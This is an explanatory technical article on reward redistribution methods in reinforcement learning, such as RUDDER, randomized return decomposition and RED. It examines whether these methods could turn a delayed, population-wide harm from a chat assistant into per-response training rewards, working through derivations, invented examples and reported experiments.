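# Return decomposition and reward redistribution for delayed harms that appear only in aggregate

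## What does it mean to turn an aggregate harm into per-response rewards?

Return decomposition is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving scores. It applies when a score comes only after a long series of actions. A separate model learns to predict that score from the whole series, and its predictions are used to split the score into a reward for each action. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed the technique for tasks with delayed rewards and tested it on Atari video games, among other tasks.

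Chat assistants built on language models pose a similar problem. Developers mostly train them on people's immediate preferences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) names conversational ratings and pairwise comparisons as typical signals, and criticises the neglect of longer-term effects on people and society. Some of those effects may build up from responses that are each acceptable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder to consider. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a finding. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, counts gradual over-reliance among the harms that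 single-session tests tend to miss.

Suppose a developer could measure such a harm, but only as one number for a whole population of users, and only long after the model gave its responses. To train the model to avoid the harm, the developer would have to turn that number into a reward for each response.

### Episodes, returns and policies

The standard definitions, as Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give them, start from an agent (the program that learns) and its environment. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the action changes the state, and the agent may then receive a number, the reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. An episode is one complete sequence of states and actions, and the return is the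 total reward of the episode:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $T$ is the number of actions. (Many algorithms give later rewards less weight; the plain sum is enough here.) The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. A harm counts as negative return.

At the end of a chess game, the agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that a win depends on more than the last move. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome is called credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961. One approach, reward redistribution, replaces the single late reward with rewards on individual moves.

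A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is what it writes next, and the policy is its probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. We can choose how much text counts as one action. An action may be a single token (a word or a piece of one), with the prompt and the tokens already written as the state. It may be a whole response, or it may be a turn in a conversation, where the state also includes the earlier exchange. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue, treats each response as a "macro-action" made up of single-token "micro-actions".

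Developers can already train on scores for whole responses, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure: developers collect human preference data, fit a reward model to the data, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is a function $r(x, y)$ that assigns a number to response $y$ given prompt $x$. A per-response reward derived from an aggregate harm could replace this score or be added to it. It would be a proxy reward, meaning a learned per-action reward that the policy trains on instead of the delayed one.

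### An invented example

In an invented example, an assistant has one million users who each receive 30 responses a month. One response in ten flatters the user, for instance by praising a weak business plan. Each flattering response raises the user's reliance on the assistant by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, which is too little for anyone reading a single conversation to notice. At the end of each month, the developer surveys a large random sample of users and keeps only their average reliance, which has risen by 0.06 points because each user received three flattering responses.

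The example assumes that this rise is a harm, but in practice somebody has to argue for that. Li and colleagues stress that a change in a user is not by itself evidence of harm, since good advice also changes people, and that an assessment has to specify the adverse outcome.

### Delay and pooling

The survey comes late and pools everybody's results, which creates two separate difficulties. Because of the delay, the developer does not know when the cause acted. A rise in March may be due to an answer from January or one from the week before the survey. Pooling also hides which of many actions was the cause. Even if the survey were held one minute after a million simultaneous answers, the developer could not tell from its average which answers had changed it.

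Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) treat the distinction mathematically in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*. In their bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. Earlier work had covered the case in which each reward arrives late but labelled with the action that earned it. In that case, delay adds a term to the regret that is proportional to $K$ times the average delay and does not grow with the number of rounds. Pike-Burke and colleagues remove the labels, so that the learner receives only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. They prove that a learner given the expected delay can still do nearly as well as it would with labels.

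The learner's method matters more here than the theorem. It plays one action in long runs, so most of what arrives during a run comes from that action. Without this kind of control or further information on how the data came about, they say, the credit assignment problem is "hopeless in a passive learning setting". Their simulations used two actions, which produced a reward in 50% and 60% of plays, over 250,000 rounds. A developer could imitate the long runs by serving one version of the assistant to everybody for some months, then another. The surveys would show which version did more harm, but not which of its responses did the harm. Testing a single response this way would require sending out identical copies of it thirty million times, which nobody can do.

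Within reinforcement learning, pooling is studied mainly in research on teams. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes settings in which several agents act under one global reward, and separates the problem of determining each agent's share from that of assigning credit over time. Pignatelli and colleagues exclude the team problem from their survey. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the combination of the two problems underexplored. A harm that appears late and only across many users presents both.

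### Three levels of pooling

The smallest pool is the set of tokens in one response. For example, a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the score records only whether the answer was right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives the length as about 500 tokens for easy problems and about 23,000 on average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a hard competition. Some widely used methods give every token the same credit, which Zhang considers crude but workable for shorter responses. The developer has a big advantage at this level because the model can answer the same problem many times, and each attempt gets its own score.

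A larger pool holds all the responses in one user's conversations. The label then applies to the user, or to a long task the user has set. Zhang reports that a task for an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) takes from 10 to over 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Order matters at this level because a reply influences what the user writes next, and Li and colleagues note that the same actions can have different consequences in a different order. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) studies groups of decisions that share one reward, where the learner sees the result of each decision before making the next. A month of one user's conversations with an assistant has much the same structure.

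The largest pool contains the responses to many users, and its label doesn't belong to any particular user. In the invented example, 30 million responses share one number. The levels are nested, so the survey average pools users, each user's reliance pools the responses that user received, and each response pools tokens. A developer who could turn the survey average into scores for single responses could use existing methods from there, since RLHF already trains a model on scores for whole responses.

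### Notation

Write $B$ for the set of responses that one measurement covers, together with their prompts:

$$B = \{(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\}$$

This set is a bag, and the one number that describes its outcome is the aggregate label, $Y$. The capital letter keeps the label apart from a response $y$. In the example $N$ is 30 million and $Y$ is −0.06. The aim is a proxy reward $r(x, y)$ whose values add up to the label:

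$$Y \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i)$$

The word "bag" comes from statistical work on data that someone has grouped, often for privacy. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, give the case of an advertiser who learns that 10% of the people who saw an advert installed the app, but not which people. Their learner sees the features of every item in a bag and only the average of the outcomes. It can fit a model by making the model's average prediction for each bag match the bag's label, which they call the bag-level loss. With sums in place of averages, and squared error, the loss over $M$ bags reads

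$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{b=1}^{M} \Big( Y_b - \sum_{i \in B_b} r(x_i, y_i) \Big)^2$$

Many choices of $r$ fit a single bag. In the example, a reward of $-2 \times 10^{-8}$ for each of the 3 million flattering answers and zero for all others adds up to −0.06. A reward of $-2 \times 10^{-9}$ for every response gives the same sum. Only a bag with a different share of flattering answers can distinguish the two. If flattery doubled to one answer in five in another month, the first reward would predict −0.12 and the second would still predict −0.06.

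Javanmard and colleagues also examine a simpler loss, which fits each item's prediction to the label of its bag. With squared error, this loss equals the bag-level loss plus a penalty on differences between predictions within a bag. For the assistant, that penalty would pull flattering and plain answers from the same month towards the same score, although the developer wants to learn the difference between them.

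A sum that matches $Y$ does not yet settle what one term of it should mean. Research on teams of agents has a precise candidate, the difference reward: the outcome with an action minus the outcome had a default replaced that action. For response $i$ it is

$$D_i = Y(B) - Y(B \text{ with } y_i \text{ replaced by a default } y_0)$$

If the default is a plain, accurate answer, each flattering answer in the example has a difference reward of $-2 \times 10^{-8}$, because it raises one user's reliance by 0.02 points and the survey averages over a million users. The developer can multiply all these rewards by the same constant without changing which policy is best, so their small size is not a problem in itself. The choice of default does matter, because even a plain, useful answer might count as raising reliance if the default were no answer at all. Zhang defines credit for language models by a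 similar contrast and warns that different reference actions define different quantities.

### A month as one episode

In principle, we can describe the whole month in reinforcement learning terms. We sort the 30 million responses by when they were sent, treat each as one action with a reward of zero, and add a last step at which the survey delivers $Y$.

| Term | A game of chess | A month of responses |
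|---|---|---|
| State | Position on the board | Condition of all users, with their conversations so far |
| Action | One move | One response to one user |
| Policy | Rule for choosing moves | The language model |
| Reward before the end | Zero | Zero |
| Return | Win, loss or draw | Survey result $Y$ |

Once the month has this form, a method that learns from complete episodes and their returns can be applied to it. The form is rather artificial, though. If one user receives an answer at 10:01 and a stranger in another country receives one at 10:02, swapping their order changes nothing unless the users talk to each other. A model that reads the month in order of time could still give the same answer different credit depending on when it came. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) deals with bags whose members are unordered and independent of one another, and concludes that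 a prediction for such a bag must stay the same however the members are shuffled. A suitable model applies one function to each member, combines the results in a way that ignores order, and then transforms the combination. Adding up $r(x_i, y_i)$ is about the simplest case. The order of responses to the same user does matter, however, so a month of chat logs is a bag of a million short sequences, not a bag of single responses.

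The steps of the long episode are also not successive states of one environment in any useful sense. Unlike a chess move, which limits the positions that can follow, an answer to one user normally has no effect on what the next user asks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical paper that shares its title with Lambert's book, observes that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent during training. An algorithm that passes credit backwards from each state to the one before it would therefore, at most steps, pass credit between unrelated interactions.

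Defining the state is also difficult. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that when the only reward comes at the end, the states must store what earlier actions contributed, or else the final reward would not follow from the final state and action. For the assistant, the last state of the month must therefore include the current reliance of all one million users, but the developer's logs contain only conversations. Unlike a chessboard, which is reset after every game, users also carry their reliance from the end of March into April.

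## How does randomized return decomposition work?

Randomized return decomposition learns a reward for each action by predicting an episode's return from a small random sample of its steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* as a less compute-intensive substitute for least-squares decomposition, which has to process every step.

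### Least-squares decomposition

RUDDER trains a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, to predict the return as it processes an episode step by step. Each step's reward is the change in this running prediction. Least-squares decomposition does without the running prediction. A model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each pair of a state and an action, and training adjusts the model until the numbers in an episode add up to the episode's return $G$. The loss is

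$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where the expectation runs over the stored episodes. If we replace steps with responses and $G$ with the aggregate label $Y$, we get the bag-level loss.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed this approach for problems with a limited number of states and actions. The separate rewards can be worked out from episode totals only if the episodes contain different mixes of steps. Suppose there are only two kinds of step, $a$ and $b$. An episode with three $a$'s and one $b$ returns −5, and an episode with one $a$ and three $b$'s returns −7. The only rewards that fit both totals are −1 for $a$ and −2 for $b$.

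Efroni and colleagues put such counts into a matrix with one row per episode and estimate the rewards by regularised linear regression. The regularisation adds a small penalty on large values, so the regression gives an answer even when the data don't determine every reward. If an agent uses these estimates to explore, its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode tends to zero. The bounds on regret also grow with the number of state–action pairs. That number is enormous for a chat assistant, which seldom receives exactly the same conversation twice, so a developer would have to use a neural network that generalises from one response to similar ones.

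Using a network creates two difficulties. First, there are far fewer returns than steps, and Ren and colleagues point out that some reward functions may fit all the returns and still be of little use for training a policy. Second, calculating the squared error for a single episode takes a lot of computation, because a program must evaluate the network at each of the episode's $T$ steps. *PriorBoost* (2024), a paper on learning from aggregate labels, describes the same obstacle for bags, because networks normally train on small batches but the bag-level loss requires all members of a bag to be in the same batch.

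### Uniform redistribution

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid both difficulties by training no reward model at all. Their method, iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), gives each state–action pair the average return of the past episodes that contained it:

$$\hat r_{\text{IRCR}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid (s,a) \text{ occurs in the episode}\,\big]$$

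This amounts to dividing each episode's return evenly among its steps and then averaging the shares each pair receives, up to a constant factor. (The method also rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1.) A pair that occurs mostly in good episodes gets a high reward. But the two episodes above each contain both $a$ and $b$, so $a$ and $b$ would both receive −6 before rescaling, although $b$ is twice as bad. IRCR can distinguish them only with episodes that contain just one of them.

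The method still works fairly well. In one demonstration, an agent moved around a 50-by-50 grid for 150 steps and then received a single score, which was higher the closer it ended to a goal. Over 15,000 episodes, the method learned sensible rewards along the diagonal from the start to the goal, but the rewards remained imprecise in the two far corners, where the agent had no need to go.

Gangwani and colleagues also used simulated robots, whose positions and movements vary continuously, so the same pair almost never recurs. Each step therefore receives the rescaled return of its own episode, and the network that estimates long-term value averages over similar steps. Across five runs per task, IRCR learned faster than a Transformer network that other researchers had trained to decompose the return by regression, although results for that network were missing on three tasks. Without redistribution,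 the same learning algorithm learned no useful behaviour. Gangwani and colleagues suggest that the regression method may have been unstable because it had to train a second network.

IRCR remains a standard baseline. For example, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with a least-squares method that sums proxy rewards over both time steps and team members.

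### Predicting the return from a sample of steps

Ren and colleagues keep the reward model but evaluate it at only $K$ steps of each episode. At every training step, the program draws a random set $I$ of $K$ different steps, adds up their proxy rewards, and multiplies the sum by $T/K$ to estimate the total for the whole episode. The randomized loss is the expected squared error of this estimate:

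$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The estimate is right on average, because every step has the same chance of selection. Its square is not, as a small invented episode shows. Let $T = 4$, $K = 2$ and $G = -10$, and let the current proxy rewards be −1, −5, 0 and −2. They add up to −8, so the least-squares loss is $(-10 + 8)^2 = 4$. There are six ways to draw two steps:

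| Sampled rewards | Sum | Estimated return (sum × 2) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −5 | −6 | −12 | 4 |
| −1, 0 | −1 | −2 | 64 |
| −1, −2 | −3 | −6 | 16 |
| −5, 0 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| −5, −2 | −7 | −14 | 16 |
| 0, −2 | −2 | −4 | 36 |

The six estimates average −8, the correct sum of the proxy rewards. The squared errors average $136/6 \approx 22.67$, which is 18.67 more than the least-squares loss. The excess is the variance of the estimates.

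Ren and colleagues prove that the loss always splits in this way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\,T^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}_t(\hat r) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}_t(\hat r)$ is the variance of the proxy rewards within one episode. In the example, the mean reward is −2, the squared deviations are 1, 9, 4 and 0, and the variance is 3.5. The added term is $16 \times 3.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 18.67$, which matches the table. It acts as a variance penalty, raising the loss more when the proxy rewards within an episode differ more.

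The penalty falls as the sample grows. For the same four rewards:

| $K$ | Least-squares loss | Variance penalty | Randomized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.67 | 22.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.22 | 10.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

When $K = T$, the sample contains the whole episode, and the method reduces to least-squares decomposition. When $K = 1$, the model must predict the entire return from a single step. If all episodes have the same length and the model is flexible enough, the optimal predicted reward for a step is the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$, which is the IRCR reward apart from the division. Values of $K$ between 1 and $T$ therefore fall between uniform redistribution and full decomposition.

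The penalty is the same whether or not the differences between the proxy rewards are real. If we lower each of the four rewards by 0.5, they add up to −10 and the least-squares loss falls to zero. The penalty is still 18.67, even if these are the true rewards. Four equal rewards of −2.5 would bring the whole loss to zero, so an even split always has the lowest loss for a single episode. Training on other episodes moves the model away from an even split, because the same function has to reproduce different returns for different mixtures of steps.

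Ren and colleagues think the penalty is useful because it selects a smooth reward function when many fit the few available returns, and because it reduces the noise in training. To test this, they built a version that removes the penalty by estimating the variance from the sampled steps and subtracting it. In the example, the six corrected squared errors, in the order of the table, are −28, 62, 14, −50, −2 and 28. They average exactly 4, but some are negative, and they vary more from draw to draw than the uncorrected errors do.

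### The experiments

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learn to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These tasks normally give a reward at every step, but the researchers delivered only the sum of those rewards, at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The reward model was a small two-layer network, and each update used four samples of $K = 64$ steps. At that setting, the penalty has about 1.5% of the weight it would have at $K = 1$. They then trained the policy on the proxy rewards with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

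The paper's experiments ran each task 30 times from different random starting points and compared randomized return decomposition with IRCR, RUDDER, GASIL and LIRPG. GASIL rewards the agent for imitating its own best past episodes, and LIRPG learns an additional reward function by checking whether it improves the real return. Randomized return decomposition generally learned faster than all four and ended with better policies. According to the paper, RUDDER suffers because predicting a distant return is hard to optimise and needs fresh episodes from the current policy, whereas randomized return decomposition can reuse old ones. The version without the penalty did worse in most tasks, which supports the argument for smoothing, at least at this episode length.

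A separate experiment varied $K$ from 1 to 128 while keeping the number of steps per update at 256, so a larger $K$ meant fewer samples per update. Larger values generally did better, but at the top of the range the gain was marginal in most tasks. It was clear only in HalfCheetah, where episodes are longest on average because they never end early. A sample of 64 steps in 1,000 was evidently enough for most of these tasks.

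Ren and colleagues also tested the method on four Atari games, with five runs each and samples of 32 steps. An episode of Pong can last more than 20,000 steps, so the full least-squares loss would take a lot of computation. The method performed best in three games, and IRCR performed best in the fourth, RoadRunner. They suspect that IRCR benefits there from not having to train a reward network to interpret images.

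These results come from favourable conditions. Each return was the sum of the step rewards in an episode, so a decomposition into a sum had to exist. A harm measured across users may not have one. The agents could also get a new return by playing another episode, and a million steps of robot training contain at least 1,000 episodes.

### Methods that keep the order of the steps

A random sample discards the order in which things happened. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, keep it. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point. A recurrent network gives each part a score, and training makes the two scores add up to the return:

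$$\big(\hat R(\text{steps before the cut}) + \hat R(\text{steps after the cut}) - G\big)^2$$

A step's contribution is then the score of the episode through that step minus the score through the previous step. If the network scored an episode at −1 after the first step, −6 after the second, −6 after the third and −8 after the fourth, the contributions would be −1, −5, 0 and −2. RUDDER also takes differences between successive outputs, but its network predicts the whole return at each point. In Diaster, a second network learns the average difference for each state–action pair, because the raw difference depends on everything that came before. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the scores fit, the resulting rewards add up to the return in expectation and lead to a nearly optimal policy.

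Lin and colleagues compared Diaster with RUDDER, IRCR and randomized return decomposition on seven MuJoCo tasks, again with one reward at the end of up to 1,000 steps, and ran each task with five random seeds. Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven tasks. It learned faster than IRCR and randomized return decomposition on most tasks, but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup. Lin and colleagues say they could not show an overwhelming superiority, and five seeds are few compared with the 30 runs in the earlier paper.

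The test of the number of cuts is more informative. With no cut, the network learns to predict the return but isn't trained to divide it sensibly. With a cut at every step, the method becomes ordinary least-squares decomposition and loses the information in the sequence. Neither extreme performed acceptably on the four tasks, and one or five cuts worked best. Training the policy directly on the raw differences, without the second network, also worsened results on all four tasks.

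*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward. For each step, the program subtracts simulated rewards for all the other steps from the return and computes how probable the remainder is under the predicted distribution. Least-squares decomposition is the special case in which all standard deviations equal 1 and the simulation adds no noise. On six robot tasks, the method in most cases beat randomized return decomposition with $K = 64$, the only method it was compared with.

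They attribute the advantage to correlation between neighbouring steps. The correlation between the rewards of successive steps was 0.92 in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.97 in HumanoidStandup, but only 0.01 in Reacher, a robot arm. They did not run their method on tasks with so little correlation, and they expect simpler methods to do about as well there. Answers to unrelated users are probably closer to that untested case than to a running robot. Both of these newer methods also have to process the whole episode for each squared error or probability, so they lose the saving from sampling.

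### What happens in a large population

None of these papers works out what the randomized loss does to a bag of unrelated responses. The following calculation is this reference's own.

Let a bag contain $N$ responses, drawn independently from the same distribution. Let $g$ be the true reward of a response and $f$ the proxy reward, and let the label be the sum of the true rewards. We measure both $g$ and $f$ as deviations from their means, because the average label already fixes the general level. We also divide the label and its estimate by $N$, which changes the loss only by a constant factor. The loss is then

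$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in I} f_i\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{N} - \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(g,f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{K}$$

The first term is the variation of the average label from bag to bag, and the last is the scatter of a sample of $K$ responses. The middle term comes from the $K$ responses that appear in both averages, since independent responses have no covariance with each other. We can minimise the loss separately for each kind of response. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $-2g/N + 2f/K = 0$, and so

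$$f = \frac{K}{N}\, g$$

With $K = 64$ and $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, the learned differences between responses shrink to 0.0064% of their true size. With 30 million responses, as in the invented example of the flattering assistant, they shrink to about 0.0002%.

The same ratio $K/N$, 0.0064%, is also the share of the variance in the labels that the 64 sampled responses would explain if we knew their true rewards exactly. Sixty-four responses out of a million give almost no information about whether the month was better or worse than usual, so the best prediction from them stays close to the average.

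Javanmard and colleagues independently check the case $K = 1$, which corresponds to the simpler of their two losses. For a linear model with independent features, bags of size $k$ and unlimited data, the squared bias in their formula tends to $(1 - 1/k)^2$ when the true coefficient vector has length 1. This is the squared error from shrinking the coefficients to $1/k$ of their true size.

Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change how the responses rank. A flattering answer would still score below a plain one, and the developer could multiply all the rewards by $N/K$ to restore their size. But the formula describes the exact minimum of the loss, which a learner reaches only in the limit of unlimited labels. With finitely many labels, the estimates also contain random error, and multiplying by $N/K$ enlarges that error by the same factor. The formulas of Javanmard and colleagues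 imply that the squared error after this correction is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of bags, regardless of how many responses each bag contains.

This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the true reward has one part that all responses in a bag share and another that varies independently between responses. If the reward model can distinguish the two, the same calculation shows that it learns the shared part at full size and shrinks only the individual part, by a factor of $K/N$. In a population of users, the shared part might be the effect of a new version of the assistant, which is visible in the monthly averages without any decomposition. The model shrinks the differences between answers within the same month.

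Correlation between steps also helps explain why sampling works on robots. If 1,000 steps were independent, a sample of 64 would leave 6.4% of the true differences between episodes. In Hopper, a good step tends to follow a good step, so episodes differ more in their average reward, and a sample is more informative about the return. If the correlation of 0.92 faded geometrically with the distance between steps, the same calculation would give roughly 60%.

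A developer could try to create this correlation by choosing which items go in each bag. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) derives an upper limit on the error of a model that assigns each bag's label to all its members, and shows that the limit is lowest when each bag groups items with similar expected labels. For the assistant, this would mean measuring users who received harmful answers separately from users who did not, so the developer would need a fair idea of which answers were harmful before training began.

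Removing the penalty also removes the shrinkage, but the resulting loss estimate is very noisy. In a bag of a million responses, the corrected squared error fluctuates from draw to draw on the scale of $\operatorname{Var}(f)/K$, while the least-squares loss it estimates is on the scale of $\operatorname{Var}(g)/N$. If the proxy rewards have their true size, the noise is about $N/K$ times as large as the loss, or some 15,600 times. Averaging it away would take hundreds of millions of draws. Evaluating the reward model once on all million responses and adding up the results would take far less computation.

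A program can compute that full sum by processing the responses in portions and keeping a running total. For a linear model, Javanmard and colleagues note that the bag-level loss requires only each bag's average features and its label, so a month of responses reduces to one row of numbers. But the same analysis shows that a linear bag-level fit without further assumptions needs at least as many bags as features. Twelve monthly surveys provide only twelve equations, however many responses each survey includes. Sampling reduces the computation needed for a long sequence, but it doesn't add labels, since a thousand different samples from the March responses would all have the same March label.

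## Has reward redistribution worked on language models?

Reward redistribution has improved language models modestly and unevenly, mostly in tasks where a program can score a response as soon as the model has written it. When researchers used only randomized return decomposition to split the scores of long conversations, the trained model performed worse than the original.

### Within one response

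RLHF normally places a response's whole score on its last token. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), must then work out which earlier tokens deserved it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, obtain token rewards from the reward model that a developer already has. Such a model is a language model with an extra layer, which turns its internal state after the last token into a score. RED applies that layer after every token, and rewards each token by the change in the score:

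$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the response. This is RUDDER's rule, with the reward model in place of the recurrent network. In the paper's example, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the reward model scores the full answer 0.8. Ordinary training puts all 0.8 on the marker that ends the response. RED gives the largest reward to the opening "Yes", where the score rises most.

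When we add up the token rewards, the intermediate scores cancel. What remains is the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. The method needs no further training. (Zhang describes RED as a small regression model trained on the reward model's internal states, but the paper itself contains no such step.)

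A weakness of RED is that reward models learn from comparisons between complete responses, so their training doesn't determine what score a partial response should get. Li and colleagues argue that even an imperfect split of the reward helps. They tested this by adding random noise to the token rewards, as large as the normal spread of rewards within a response, and adjusting the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Training still worked better than with a single score at the end. The method is therefore robust to noise in the split, but this also means that a better-trained model is weak evidence that RED has found the words that matter.

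The main experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaMA and LLaMA3 from Meta, and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. On a question-answering task, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. Some of these comparisons were ties.

| Model | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
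| LLaMA3 | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

RED made a large difference to LLaMA, the oldest of the three models. On the other two, it raised wins and losses by about the same amount, so the margin of wins over losses barely changed (from 12.5 to 13 points on LLaMA3, and from 6.5 to 5 on Qwen2.5). Average reward-model scores still rose on all three. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, the share of wins rose by 9 points on LLaMA and 5.5 on Qwen2.5, and fell by half a point on LLaMA3.

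A third experiment, closer to the problem of harm, used one reward model for helpfulness and another, the cost model, for harmfulness. RED split both scores over the tokens. When PPO trained on half the difference between the two scores, RED raised the share of safe responses from 50.3% to 54.9% on LLaMA and from 58.2% to 65.3% on LLaMA3. With RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, RED lowered the share from 44.2% to 37.0%. The helpfulness score rose, but the harmfulness score rose more. On the reported averages, half the difference fell from 0.24 to 0.11, so RED also worsened the measure that training was meant to improve. Li and colleagues say that RLOO failed to distinguish the two objectives.

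The problem is harder for reasoning models, because they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving an answer that a program can check. The common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on how far the attempt scored above or below the group's average.

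*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to this setting. (The computer scientist Sepp Hochreiter is an author of both papers.) As in RUDDER, the ideal reward for a step is the change it causes in expected return. At any point in its reasoning, the model can either answer or continue, so the expected return has one part for each possibility.

To estimate the first part, a program reads off the probability $\hat R$ that the model would give the known correct answer if it had to answer immediately. For the second, it reads off the probability $\hat v$ that the model would continue with a reference solution, meaning a worked solution supplied with the problem. A segment of the working then receives

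$$\sigma = (\hat R_{\text{after}} - \hat R_{\text{before}}) + (\hat v_{\text{after}} - \hat v_{\text{before}})$$

and the program rescales these values into shares of the attempt's credit. Suppose, leaving $\hat v$ aside, that the probability of the correct answer is 0.1 at the start, 0.1 after the first segment, 0.6 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The changes are 0, 0.5 and 0.3, so the segments get 0%, 62.5% and 37.5% of the credit.

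RREDCoT splits the working into segments at line breaks and similar marks, then merges neighbours in which the model was least uncertain about its next token. It takes much less compute than finishing the solution many times from every point, because reading probabilities doesn't require generating new text. For comparison, the researchers ran the repeated completions on 30 competition questions with at most 40 segments each, which took 100 GPU-hours. RREDCoT's credits correlated fairly well with the results, especially late in the working.

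The estimate counts only the reference solution, so a correct solution that takes another route adds nothing to $\hat v$. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the resulting bias explicitly and concede that the estimated differences could be "nonsensical" if a problem has several very different solutions, though they expect this to be rare in mathematics. The rescaling has a smaller problem. The main experiment divides by the sum of the absolute values, so the shares add up to one only if no segment lowered the probabilities. Redistribution is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if every attempt keeps its original total. That requires shares that add up to one, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover an attempt that contains a harmful segment.

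They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on mathematics problems, allowing up to 25,000 tokens per attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

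RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of the five tests. An AIME paper has 30 questions. Averaged over eight attempts at each, RREDCoT's score was less than two questions higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and half a question lower on AIME 2025. Redistribution also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and GRPO could have used the extra computation for more attempts. Zhang points out that no paper in the survey systematically settles whether a fixed budget is better used for more attempts or for finer credit assignment.

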